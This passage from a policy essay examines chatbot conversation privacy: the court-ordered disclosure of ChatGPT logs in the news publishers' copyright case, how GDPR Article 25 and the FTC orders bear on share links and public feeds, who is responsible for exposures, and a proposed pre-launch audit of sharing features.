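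The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations and later agreed to 20 million. OpenAI began removing identifying details, but the two sides disagreed about whether the publishers should get the whole sample or only the relevant part. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

OpenAI objected that nearly all of these conversations had nothing to do with the case. The publishers' own expert had estimated that 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million were relevant (0.001% to 0.006%). OpenAI offered to find these by searching for key terms and for runs of words matching the publishers' texts, and to describe the rest with automatic labels. It also argued that its users had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object, and that removing names left their medical and financial details in place. As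 evidence, it cited the case of Thelma Arnold, whom the Times's own reporters had found. It added that the Times had so far kept its own staff's chatbot logs out of the case on similar grounds.

Wang found the other conversations relevant too, because OpenAI's defense rests partly on ChatGPT's many ordinary uses. This is the best argument for the order, since a company shouldn't be able to rely on evidence its opponents can't examine. The newspapers also said their lawyers and experts had given OpenAI "zero cause for concern" during two years under the case's confidentiality rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. OpenAI replied that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

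The court relied on three safeguards: reducing the logs from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, removing identifying details, and keeping the material confidential under a protective order. None of these gives users a say. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complained that nobody had asked or notified users, although it mistook 20 million conversations for 20 million people.

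District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that he held no rule required Wang to choose the least burdensome option. OpenAI had relied on an earlier ruling that protected irrelevant wiretapped calls. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) explains that Stein distinguished that ruling partly because ChatGPT users had disclosed their words voluntarily. He reviewed Wang's orders only for clear error or misapplication of the law, so his decision doesn't establish that hers was the best solution.

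The point about voluntary disclosure is weak under contextual integrity, because users disclosed their words to OpenAI, not to a newspaper's lawyers. But a legal requirement can be an acceptable transmission principle, and courts often obtain records about people who are not involved in a case. How widely the conversations can be shared matters more.

On that measure, the AOL comparison only partly supports OpenAI's argument. AOL let anyone download its file, while the court's order binds a limited group of readers who could face penalties for a leak. AOL also published up to three months of each chosen person's searches. If the publishers picked ChatGPT conversations roughly at random from 20 billion, a user with 1,000 conversations would have about one in the sample. That would seldom be enough to build a profile like Arnold's, though a single long conversation can be.

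A neutral expert could probably have protected users better by searching the whole sample and showing both sides only the matches, the overall counts and a small random selection of the rest. OpenAI's proposal was close to this, but the publishers had little reason to trust their opponent's searches. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of misleading them for two years about its ability to search its data and logs (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users (24matins, 2026, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*).

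The demands have grown since Stein's ruling. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, dating from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). OpenAI had only recently discovered them, and the two sides were to discuss privacy protections in a confidential meeting (Whitford and Rubenfeld, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, 2026). Microsoft has handed over 8.2 million Copilot conversations and told the court that 59,545 of them, or 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content (Abu-Fadel, *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, 2026).

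OpenAI now uses the first sample in its own defence. Its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers have asked the court to decide part of the case without a trial and were still waiting for a ruling in early November 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

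## Legal duties and oversight of sharing features

A court can order a company to hand over conversations, but few laws cover how a company lets its users publish them. The closest rule is in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Under *Article 25 data protection by design and by default*, a company's default settings must not open personal data to "an indefinite number of natural persons" without "the individual's intervention". A product therefore may not make a user's personal conversations public unless the user acts first.

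### What counts as intervention

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, interprets the rule in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). The Board says a company must limit access first, then give people a chance to intervene before it publishes anything about them, for example by asking for their consent or offering a setting that lets them control public access. It considers this especially important for children, and on the open internet, where search engines can spread data further than anyone intended.

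The Board wrote this before chatbots had share links, so applying it to them takes some judgement. Grok's guest chats, which were always open to anyone with the address, are the easiest case. Guests who typed a question had not decided who could read it, so they had not intervened. Grok also sent the chats' addresses to outside companies. If the addresses had stayed secret, xAI could fairly argue that the pages were not really open to an indefinite number of people.

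An open link is harder to judge. The user has pressed a button to create it, usually to show the chat to a particular person. On a lenient reading, creating the link counts as the intervention, because the window displayed a notice that anyone with the link could view the chat. On a stricter reading, a user who sends a chat to her sister has chosen one reader, and the company needs a further decision from her before it makes the chat available to everyone.

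The stricter reading better fits the Board's concern about search engines. Under it, a company could still offer open links if the share window explains them and the company keeps the pages out of search results unless the user asks otherwise. No court or regulator appears to have settled the question.

ChatGPT's checkbox meets the wording of Article 25(2) more easily, since it was unticked by default. But consent under the GDPR must also be specific and informed, and a user who thought "discoverable" meant that friends could find the chat had not understood what they were agreeing to. The Board counts a product's "layout and appearance" among the things a company must design with privacy in mind, so a regulator could examine the small grey text under the checkbox as well as the default setting.

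The Board also holds that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If a company relies on consent and lets users publish a chat in two clicks, it can't make them search through menus to take it down.

The maximum fine for breaching only Article 25 of the GDPR is €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Both limits double if the company also breached one of the GDPR's basic principles, such as fairness or transparency. Regulators found such breaches in both leading cases on public defaults.

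### Children's accounts on Instagram and TikTok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises Meta and TikTok for the EU because both have their European headquarters in Dublin. In September 2022 it fined Meta €405 million over the Instagram accounts of users aged 13 to 17. Instagram had made their personal accounts public by default. It had also displayed the phone numbers or email addresses of children who switched to a business account.

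The DPC considered the public default unacceptable even though the children could have made their accounts private, because their posts were open to everyone before they had made any choice. It also faulted Meta for not formally assessing the risks beforehand.

A year later the DPC fined TikTok €345 million over how it handled children's accounts in the last five months of 2020. The accounts were also public by default, and TikTok had not told children clearly enough that people without an account could watch their videos.

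The TikTok case is more useful for judging share windows, because TikTok had offered children a choice. During registration, a pop-up invited them to make their account private, but the account stayed public if they pressed "Skip". When they posted a video, another pop-up showed "Post Now" in bold, dark text and "Cancel" in lighter text. A child who wanted to keep the video private had to cancel and then look for the right setting. The EDPB, which stepped in because the national regulators disagreed, found that both designs unfairly nudged children towards publishing, so the way a company presents a choice can break the law even if the user clicks to accept.

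Both companies had changed their defaults before they were fined. TikTok made the accounts of under-16s private in January 2021, eight months before the DPC opened its inquiry. Instagram did the same for new users under 16 in July 2021, when the DPC was already investigating it. A British code that calls for high-privacy settings for children was about to take full effect, and it may have influenced these changes as much as the Irish inquiries did.

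Neither decision establishes that a public default is unlawful for adults. Article 25(2) makes no exception for adults, but the DPC gave great weight to the dangers for children, such as contact from strangers. A company that published adults' conversations by default could argue that adults understand the risk better than children do. This argument would be weak for a chatbot, which people use for private matters, and stronger for a site where people go to be seen.

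### American orders on Buzz, Facebook and Venmo

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 25. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so its cases mostly concerned companies whose actions differed from what they told users.

- **Google Buzz:** The FTC alleged that Google had used information from Gmail to start a social network without permission. Google had even enrolled people in some features after they clicked "Nah, go to my inbox".
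- **Facebook:** In December 2009 the company made some information public, including friends lists, that users might have chosen to hide.
- **Venmo:** Users had to change two settings to keep all their payments private. If they changed only one, the other person in a payment could still make it public, and Venmo had not explained this properly.

| Order | Payment under the order | Main requirements | What happened next |
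|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2011 | None | Consent before sharing data more widely than promised; a privacy programme; outside assessments every two years for 20 years | Google closed Buzz. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million over claims that it broke the order by misleading Safari users about tracking |
| Facebook, 2012 | None | Consent before overriding privacy settings; a privacy programme; outside assessments every two years for 20 years | In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over claims that it broke the order |
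| PayPal (Venmo), 2018 | None | Clear explanations of the privacy settings; outside assessments every two years for 10 years | Payments stayed public by default |

None of the three orders required a private default. The effect is clearest in the Venmo order, which the company could comply with by describing its settings accurately, without changing them.

The outside assessments were also weaker than they sound. The accounting firm PwC reviewed Facebook's privacy programme for the two years to February 2017 and found its controls effective, even though Facebook already knew during that period that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

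The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook is much stricter. The assessor must do its own sampling and testing and may not rely mainly on what managers say. The company must review the privacy risks of each new or modified product before launch, and its chief executive must certify compliance every quarter. If an incident compromises the data of 500 or more users, the company must report it to the FTC within 30 days.

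These duties still applied to Meta when it launched the Discover feed in 2025. Meta should therefore have a written review of the feed, but the review is not public, so outsiders cannot check it to see whether anyone predicted the accidental posts. In 2023 the FTC proposed going further by barring Meta from launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied. Meta has fought the proposal in court.

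### What has followed the chatbot cases

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have fined a company or ordered it to change its product over the shared conversations that showed up in Google search results or Meta AI's feed. Most of the known responses are complaints, comments, or inquiries into other issues.

Mozilla's petition put public pressure on Meta but had no legal force. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they use or share what people tell the chatbots, but its main concern was harm to children and teenagers. The FTC was starting a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

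Regulators have paid more attention to Grok, though not over the conversations that search engines had listed. The Irish DPC opened one inquiry in April 2025 into the use of Europeans' posts on X to train Grok, and another in February 2026 into sexualised images.

*Claude-samtaler ble søkbare for alle* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that, after the Claude exposure of July 2026, Norway's data protection authority thought Anthropic should have foreseen the risk. Norway applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, so the comment suggests how one regulator might approach a case. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit, listed the exposure in its database as *Anthropic criticized for privacy-by-design failures due to alleged exposure of user data* (Cox, 2026), but a listing there is not a complaint to a regulator.

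The LeakyLM researchers submitted their findings on trackers to authorities in the EU and Britain on 13 April 2026. According to Cornelißen, Spain's regulator, the AEPD, cited the work in May and asked the EDPB to discuss it at a meeting in June. The researchers do not report the outcome. In late September, del Castillo (2026) reported in *Investigadores españoles demuestran que ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude y otras IA filtran datos* that European authorities were analysing the findings.

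According to IMDEA Networks, the companies lack a clear legal basis under the GDPR for this data sharing and tell users too little about it. The full paper does not reach a legal conclusion. Another European law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires sites to get consent before using tracking pixels or lasting identifiers. Cornelißen explains that, in the EDPB's view, consent is also required when a script in the browser passes the data through the company's own server.

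A class action may have changed Perplexity's conduct faster than any regulator. The company dropped Meta's tracker soon after users filed the suit, which LeakyLM identifies as *Doe v. Perplexity AI*. However, the suit doesn't test whether a share window was clear enough.

New American chatbot laws mostly address dangers other than the exposure of private conversations. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are not human and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. New York has a similar law. Utah's HB 452 is more relevant because it bars the makers of mental health chatbots from selling users' messages or sharing them with third parties, with some exceptions. But it covers only that kind of chatbot and does not address users publishing conversations by mistake.

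The lack of decisions does not mean that regulators have cleared anyone. The Instagram and TikTok inquiries each took about two years, so if a regulator had opened a case on Claude in August 2026, a decision in the summer of 2028 would be normal. The share window in question would probably have disappeared long before then.

### Who should answer for an exposure

Suppose the woman who wrote about her miscarriage sends an open link to her sister, who posts it in a forum to ask for advice. Google lists the page and an archive saves it. Five parties contributed to the exposure, and each can blame another.

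The provider's best argument, which Anthropic also made to Nolan, is that the user chose to share. Only the woman knew what was in the chat and whom she trusted, and it would be patronising for a company to second-guess adults about their own words. This argument is persuasive when someone publishes deliberately, but much weaker when the company wrote the label, chose the default and failed to keep the page out of search results.

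Google's best argument, which it made to MediaPost, is that publishers control whether search engines index their pages. A company that lists billions of pages also can't know that one of them contains a private family matter. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Google Spain* in 2014 that a search engine operator is responsible for its own listings. People can ask it to remove some results from searches for their name. This would help the woman if her name were in the chat, but it wouldn't stop strangers from finding the chat by searching for every address on a chatbot's website.

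The archive can argue that it preserves evidence that companies would otherwise erase, and that nobody could run a web archive if they had to ask permission for each page. It is still responsible for what it does after a complaint. In the Board's view, a company that finds personal data in public needs its own legal basis to use it for its own purposes, even if the person agreed to the original publication.

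The user can argue that she wanted one reader and couldn't have foreseen the others. Official advice still often starts with what users should do. The AEPD's January 2026 guide to AI tools makes ten recommendations, including not to upload personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Agency published guide on protecting privacy while using AI tools* (2026). This is prudent, but someone who wants help with an email about sick leave can hardly follow it. Christakis cites the EDPB's warning that notices like this risk shifting responsibility onto users while the product still encourages them to confide.

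The woman's sister broke a confidence, perhaps without thinking, and the woman may well be angrier with her than with any company.

The provider should be held responsible first for an accidental exposure because only it could have prevented the exposure for all users at once. It controlled the wording, the access check and the instructions to crawlers. Google and the archive should be held responsible if they ignored those instructions or handled removal requests slowly. A user should be held responsible for deliberately publishing something that harms others.

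Under the GDPR, a company that has to erase personal data it published must also take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that the person wants links and copies removed. A provider therefore can't just delete a shared conversation and leave the person to write to every search engine.

### People who did not press the button

Article 25(2) refers to the intervention of "the individual", which in the GDPR means the person the data is about, so the woman's click does not count as her partner's intervention. Read strictly, the rule would stop a chatbot company from making public any chat that describes someone who has not agreed. Regulators do not seem to have applied it that way to users' posts, and doing so would make most memoirs and complaints hard to publish on a platform.

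The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities, so the woman can show the chat to her sister without worrying about data protection law. She would lose that exemption if she published the chat openly. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on her home page and mentioned that one of them had injured her foot. Lindqvist had meant no harm, but the household exemption did not cover her page because anyone could read it.

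In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that the operator of an online marketplace must identify adverts with sensitive data before publishing them, check that the advertiser is the person the data is about or has that person's consent, and take measures against copying. Somebody had placed an advert on a Romanian website run by Russmedia that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

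How far the ruling applies beyond advertising sites is still unsettled. A public feed of conversations resembles the marketplace in some ways, since the company sets up the feed, arranges the posts and profits from the attention they get. If the same duties apply, the company could not rely on the user's word alone to publish a chat about a partner's depression. A private link sent to one friend resembles the case much less.

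For children, the safest rule is to offer no public feed and no open links, since a 14-year-old who shares a chat about self-harm may not foresee who will read it four years later. Children could still share homework with named people. In 2025, Britain added a duty to its version of Article 25 that requires online services children are likely to use to take into account children's need for greater protection. A company that doesn't know its users' ages must either check them, which means collecting more personal data, or give everyone the cautious setting, which is usually better.

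Employees can expose their clients' data by sharing a chatbot conversation. Suppose an accountant pastes a client's payroll into a chatbot to find an error, then sends a colleague a link that anyone can open. The accountant's firm will usually be responsible for the payroll data under the GDPR or its contract with the client. If strangers could read the data, the firm may have to notify a regulator within 72 hours of finding out, and the client can sue for breach of confidence even if the chatbot's warnings were clear.

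Mishcon de Reya advises firms in this position to save the addresses, screenshots and logs before asking anyone to remove the pages, because they will need to work out what was visible and for how long. They should also search the web for their own name, email domains and project names. Cornelißen recommends keeping work out of private chatbot accounts. A ban will work better if the firm also gives staff an approved chatbot whose shared links open only for colleagues, because staff will still have the tasks they were using chatbots for.

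### A review that an outside auditor could run

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects companies to be able to show that their safeguards work, with measurements if possible. A policy document is poor evidence that they do, so an auditor should use the product as a stranger, a guest and a child would, and record what happens.

| Check before launch | Evidence | Who signs | Stop the release if |
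|---|---|---|---|
| Are unshared chats closed? | The addresses of test chats from every type of account, opened in a signed-out browser | Head of engineering | A stranger can read one |
| Do users understand the audience? | Raw answers from people who used the share window without help | Head of product | The error rate exceeds a limit set before the test |
| Can search engines read the noindex? | Responses to requests from outside the company, and the live robots.txt | Head of engineering | A block hides the noindex, or any type of page lacks one |
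| Do trackers receive chats? | Recorded traffic for each cookie choice and account type | Head of security | An outside company gets the text, title or address |
| Does the copy match the preview? | Comparison of test chats that include files, edits and generated documents | Head of product | The reader sees something the preview left out |
| Does removal work? | Timed attempts to open the page, documents and preview images after the owner closes the link | Head of engineering | Anything still opens |
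| Are children and other people protected? | Test accounts with a child's age, and a removal request from someone without an account | Head of product | A child can publish, or the request goes nowhere |

These checks would probably have caught the main chatbot failures. Grok's guest chats fail the first check, ChatGPT's checkbox and Meta AI's button might well have failed the second, and Claude's conflicting instructions fail the third.

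A good model for the tracker check is the work of Bekos and colleagues, who modified the browser to link each data transfer to the user action that triggered it. An engineer can then see whether the leak began when the user typed, opened a chat or pressed "Share". The auditor also has to test what happens after a user declines cookies, because a consent screen is no evidence of what the site does. In the IMDEA study, rejecting cookies left 80.8% of third-party services active, according to Rijo, and trackers on four of the nine chatbots kept collecting data.

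When companies use other firms' software, the EDPB advises them to switch off any functions that lack a legal basis. An auditor should ask for a list of every outside script on the share pages, showing which employee approved each one and why. The company should remove any script that nobody can give a reason for.

A senior executive, as well as the heads of department, should sign the whole review, as Meta's chief executive must under the 2019 settlement. The data protection officer, who must monitor compliance independently under the GDPR, should write an opinion but not approve the release. Otherwise, the officer would later have to judge their own decision. If a serious risk remains that the company cannot reduce, the GDPR requires it to consult the regulator before launch.

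After launch, the company's duty continues, because the Board expects regular reviews as products and risks change. The auditor should repeat the technical checks whenever the company changes the share window, the trackers or the web addresses, and at least every three months. Some tests should come without notice. The company should also record each month:

- the number of open links, and how many belong to people who have not used them for a year
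- the proportion of a random sample that search engines list
- the proportion of sharers who correctly say who can read their chat
- the time it takes to act on removal requests, including those from people mentioned in a chat

A company should publish these figures and the auditor's main findings once a year. The public now has to rely on counts by journalists and Reddit users.

The law is less clear on whether a provider must report a particular incident. The GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline applies to a "breach of security" that leads to, for example, unauthorised disclosure, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. A provider can argue that a share page opened exactly as designed, so there was no breach. A regulator might answer that Anthropic had tried to keep crawlers away and that its measures failed.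 A provider would do better to report any large listing of private-looking chats, because reporting is a small burden and users need to know either way.

A company should also pause a sharing feature that is already running if it finds that strangers can open unshared chats, or that search engines are listing shared chats nobody asked to publish. It should stop creating new open links until it has fixed the cause. Meta's pause of sharing in Muse shows that even a very large company can do this.

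An auditor whom the company pays may still be reluctant to stop a launch. PwC's favourable review of Facebook shows that an auditor's approval can be unreliable. A contract that lasted several years and that the company could not end over an unwelcome result would help, as would giving the regulator the full report.

### Small developers and useful sharing

The GDPR applies to a company with three employees as well as to Meta, though the smaller company can afford less. The Board accepts that cost may influence which measures a company chooses, but not whether it follows the principles.

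Most of the safeguards cost little to build. A small developer can generate a long random address with standard software, send a noindex header with one line of configuration, and leave trackers off the share page. A sign-in check for named recipients takes longer, but many developers already use an outside service for accounts. The expensive parts are a large user test, the outside audit and legal advice.

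*Data Protection by Design and by Default* (Bygrave, 2017) argued that Article 25 had flaws, including weak incentives, that would probably limit its influence on how engineers build systems. Vague rules also make legal advice more expensive. A large company can pay lawyers to argue about what "intervention" means, but a small one may ignore the question or drop the feature. A short official rule for share links, such as "closed until shared, and kept out of search unless the user asks", would be easier on small developers.

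The European Commission has also proposed reducing paperwork for small and medium-sized companies, according to Garrigues' *Data Economy, Privacy and Cybersecurity Newsletter* (2025). The main change would exempt more of them from keeping detailed records of how they use data. This would save time without making anybody's chats more public, because Article 25 would still apply.

Audits could also vary with the risk. The company behind a recipe chatbot with a few thousand open links could run the checks itself and publish the results. An outside audit makes sense for a public feed of conversations or a general-purpose chatbot with millions of users. The number of employees is a poor guide to risk, since a tiny company can run a therapy chatbot whose conversations would do great harm if exposed.

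The *Russmedia* duties are harder to adapt to small services. A small forum cannot verify the identity of everyone whose illness or divorce appears in a post, and it might respond by deleting any post about a named person. That could silence people with good reasons to speak, such as someone describing abuse by a former partner. Courts should be cautious about extending these duties to ordinary discussion and more willing to apply them to companies that promote strangers' confessions in a feed.

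Data protection by default, by contrast, suppresses very little, since anyone can still publish a chat with an extra click. The greater danger is that companies comply by adding another box that people tick without reading. Regulators could discourage this by asking for the user test results before accepting the click as a choice.
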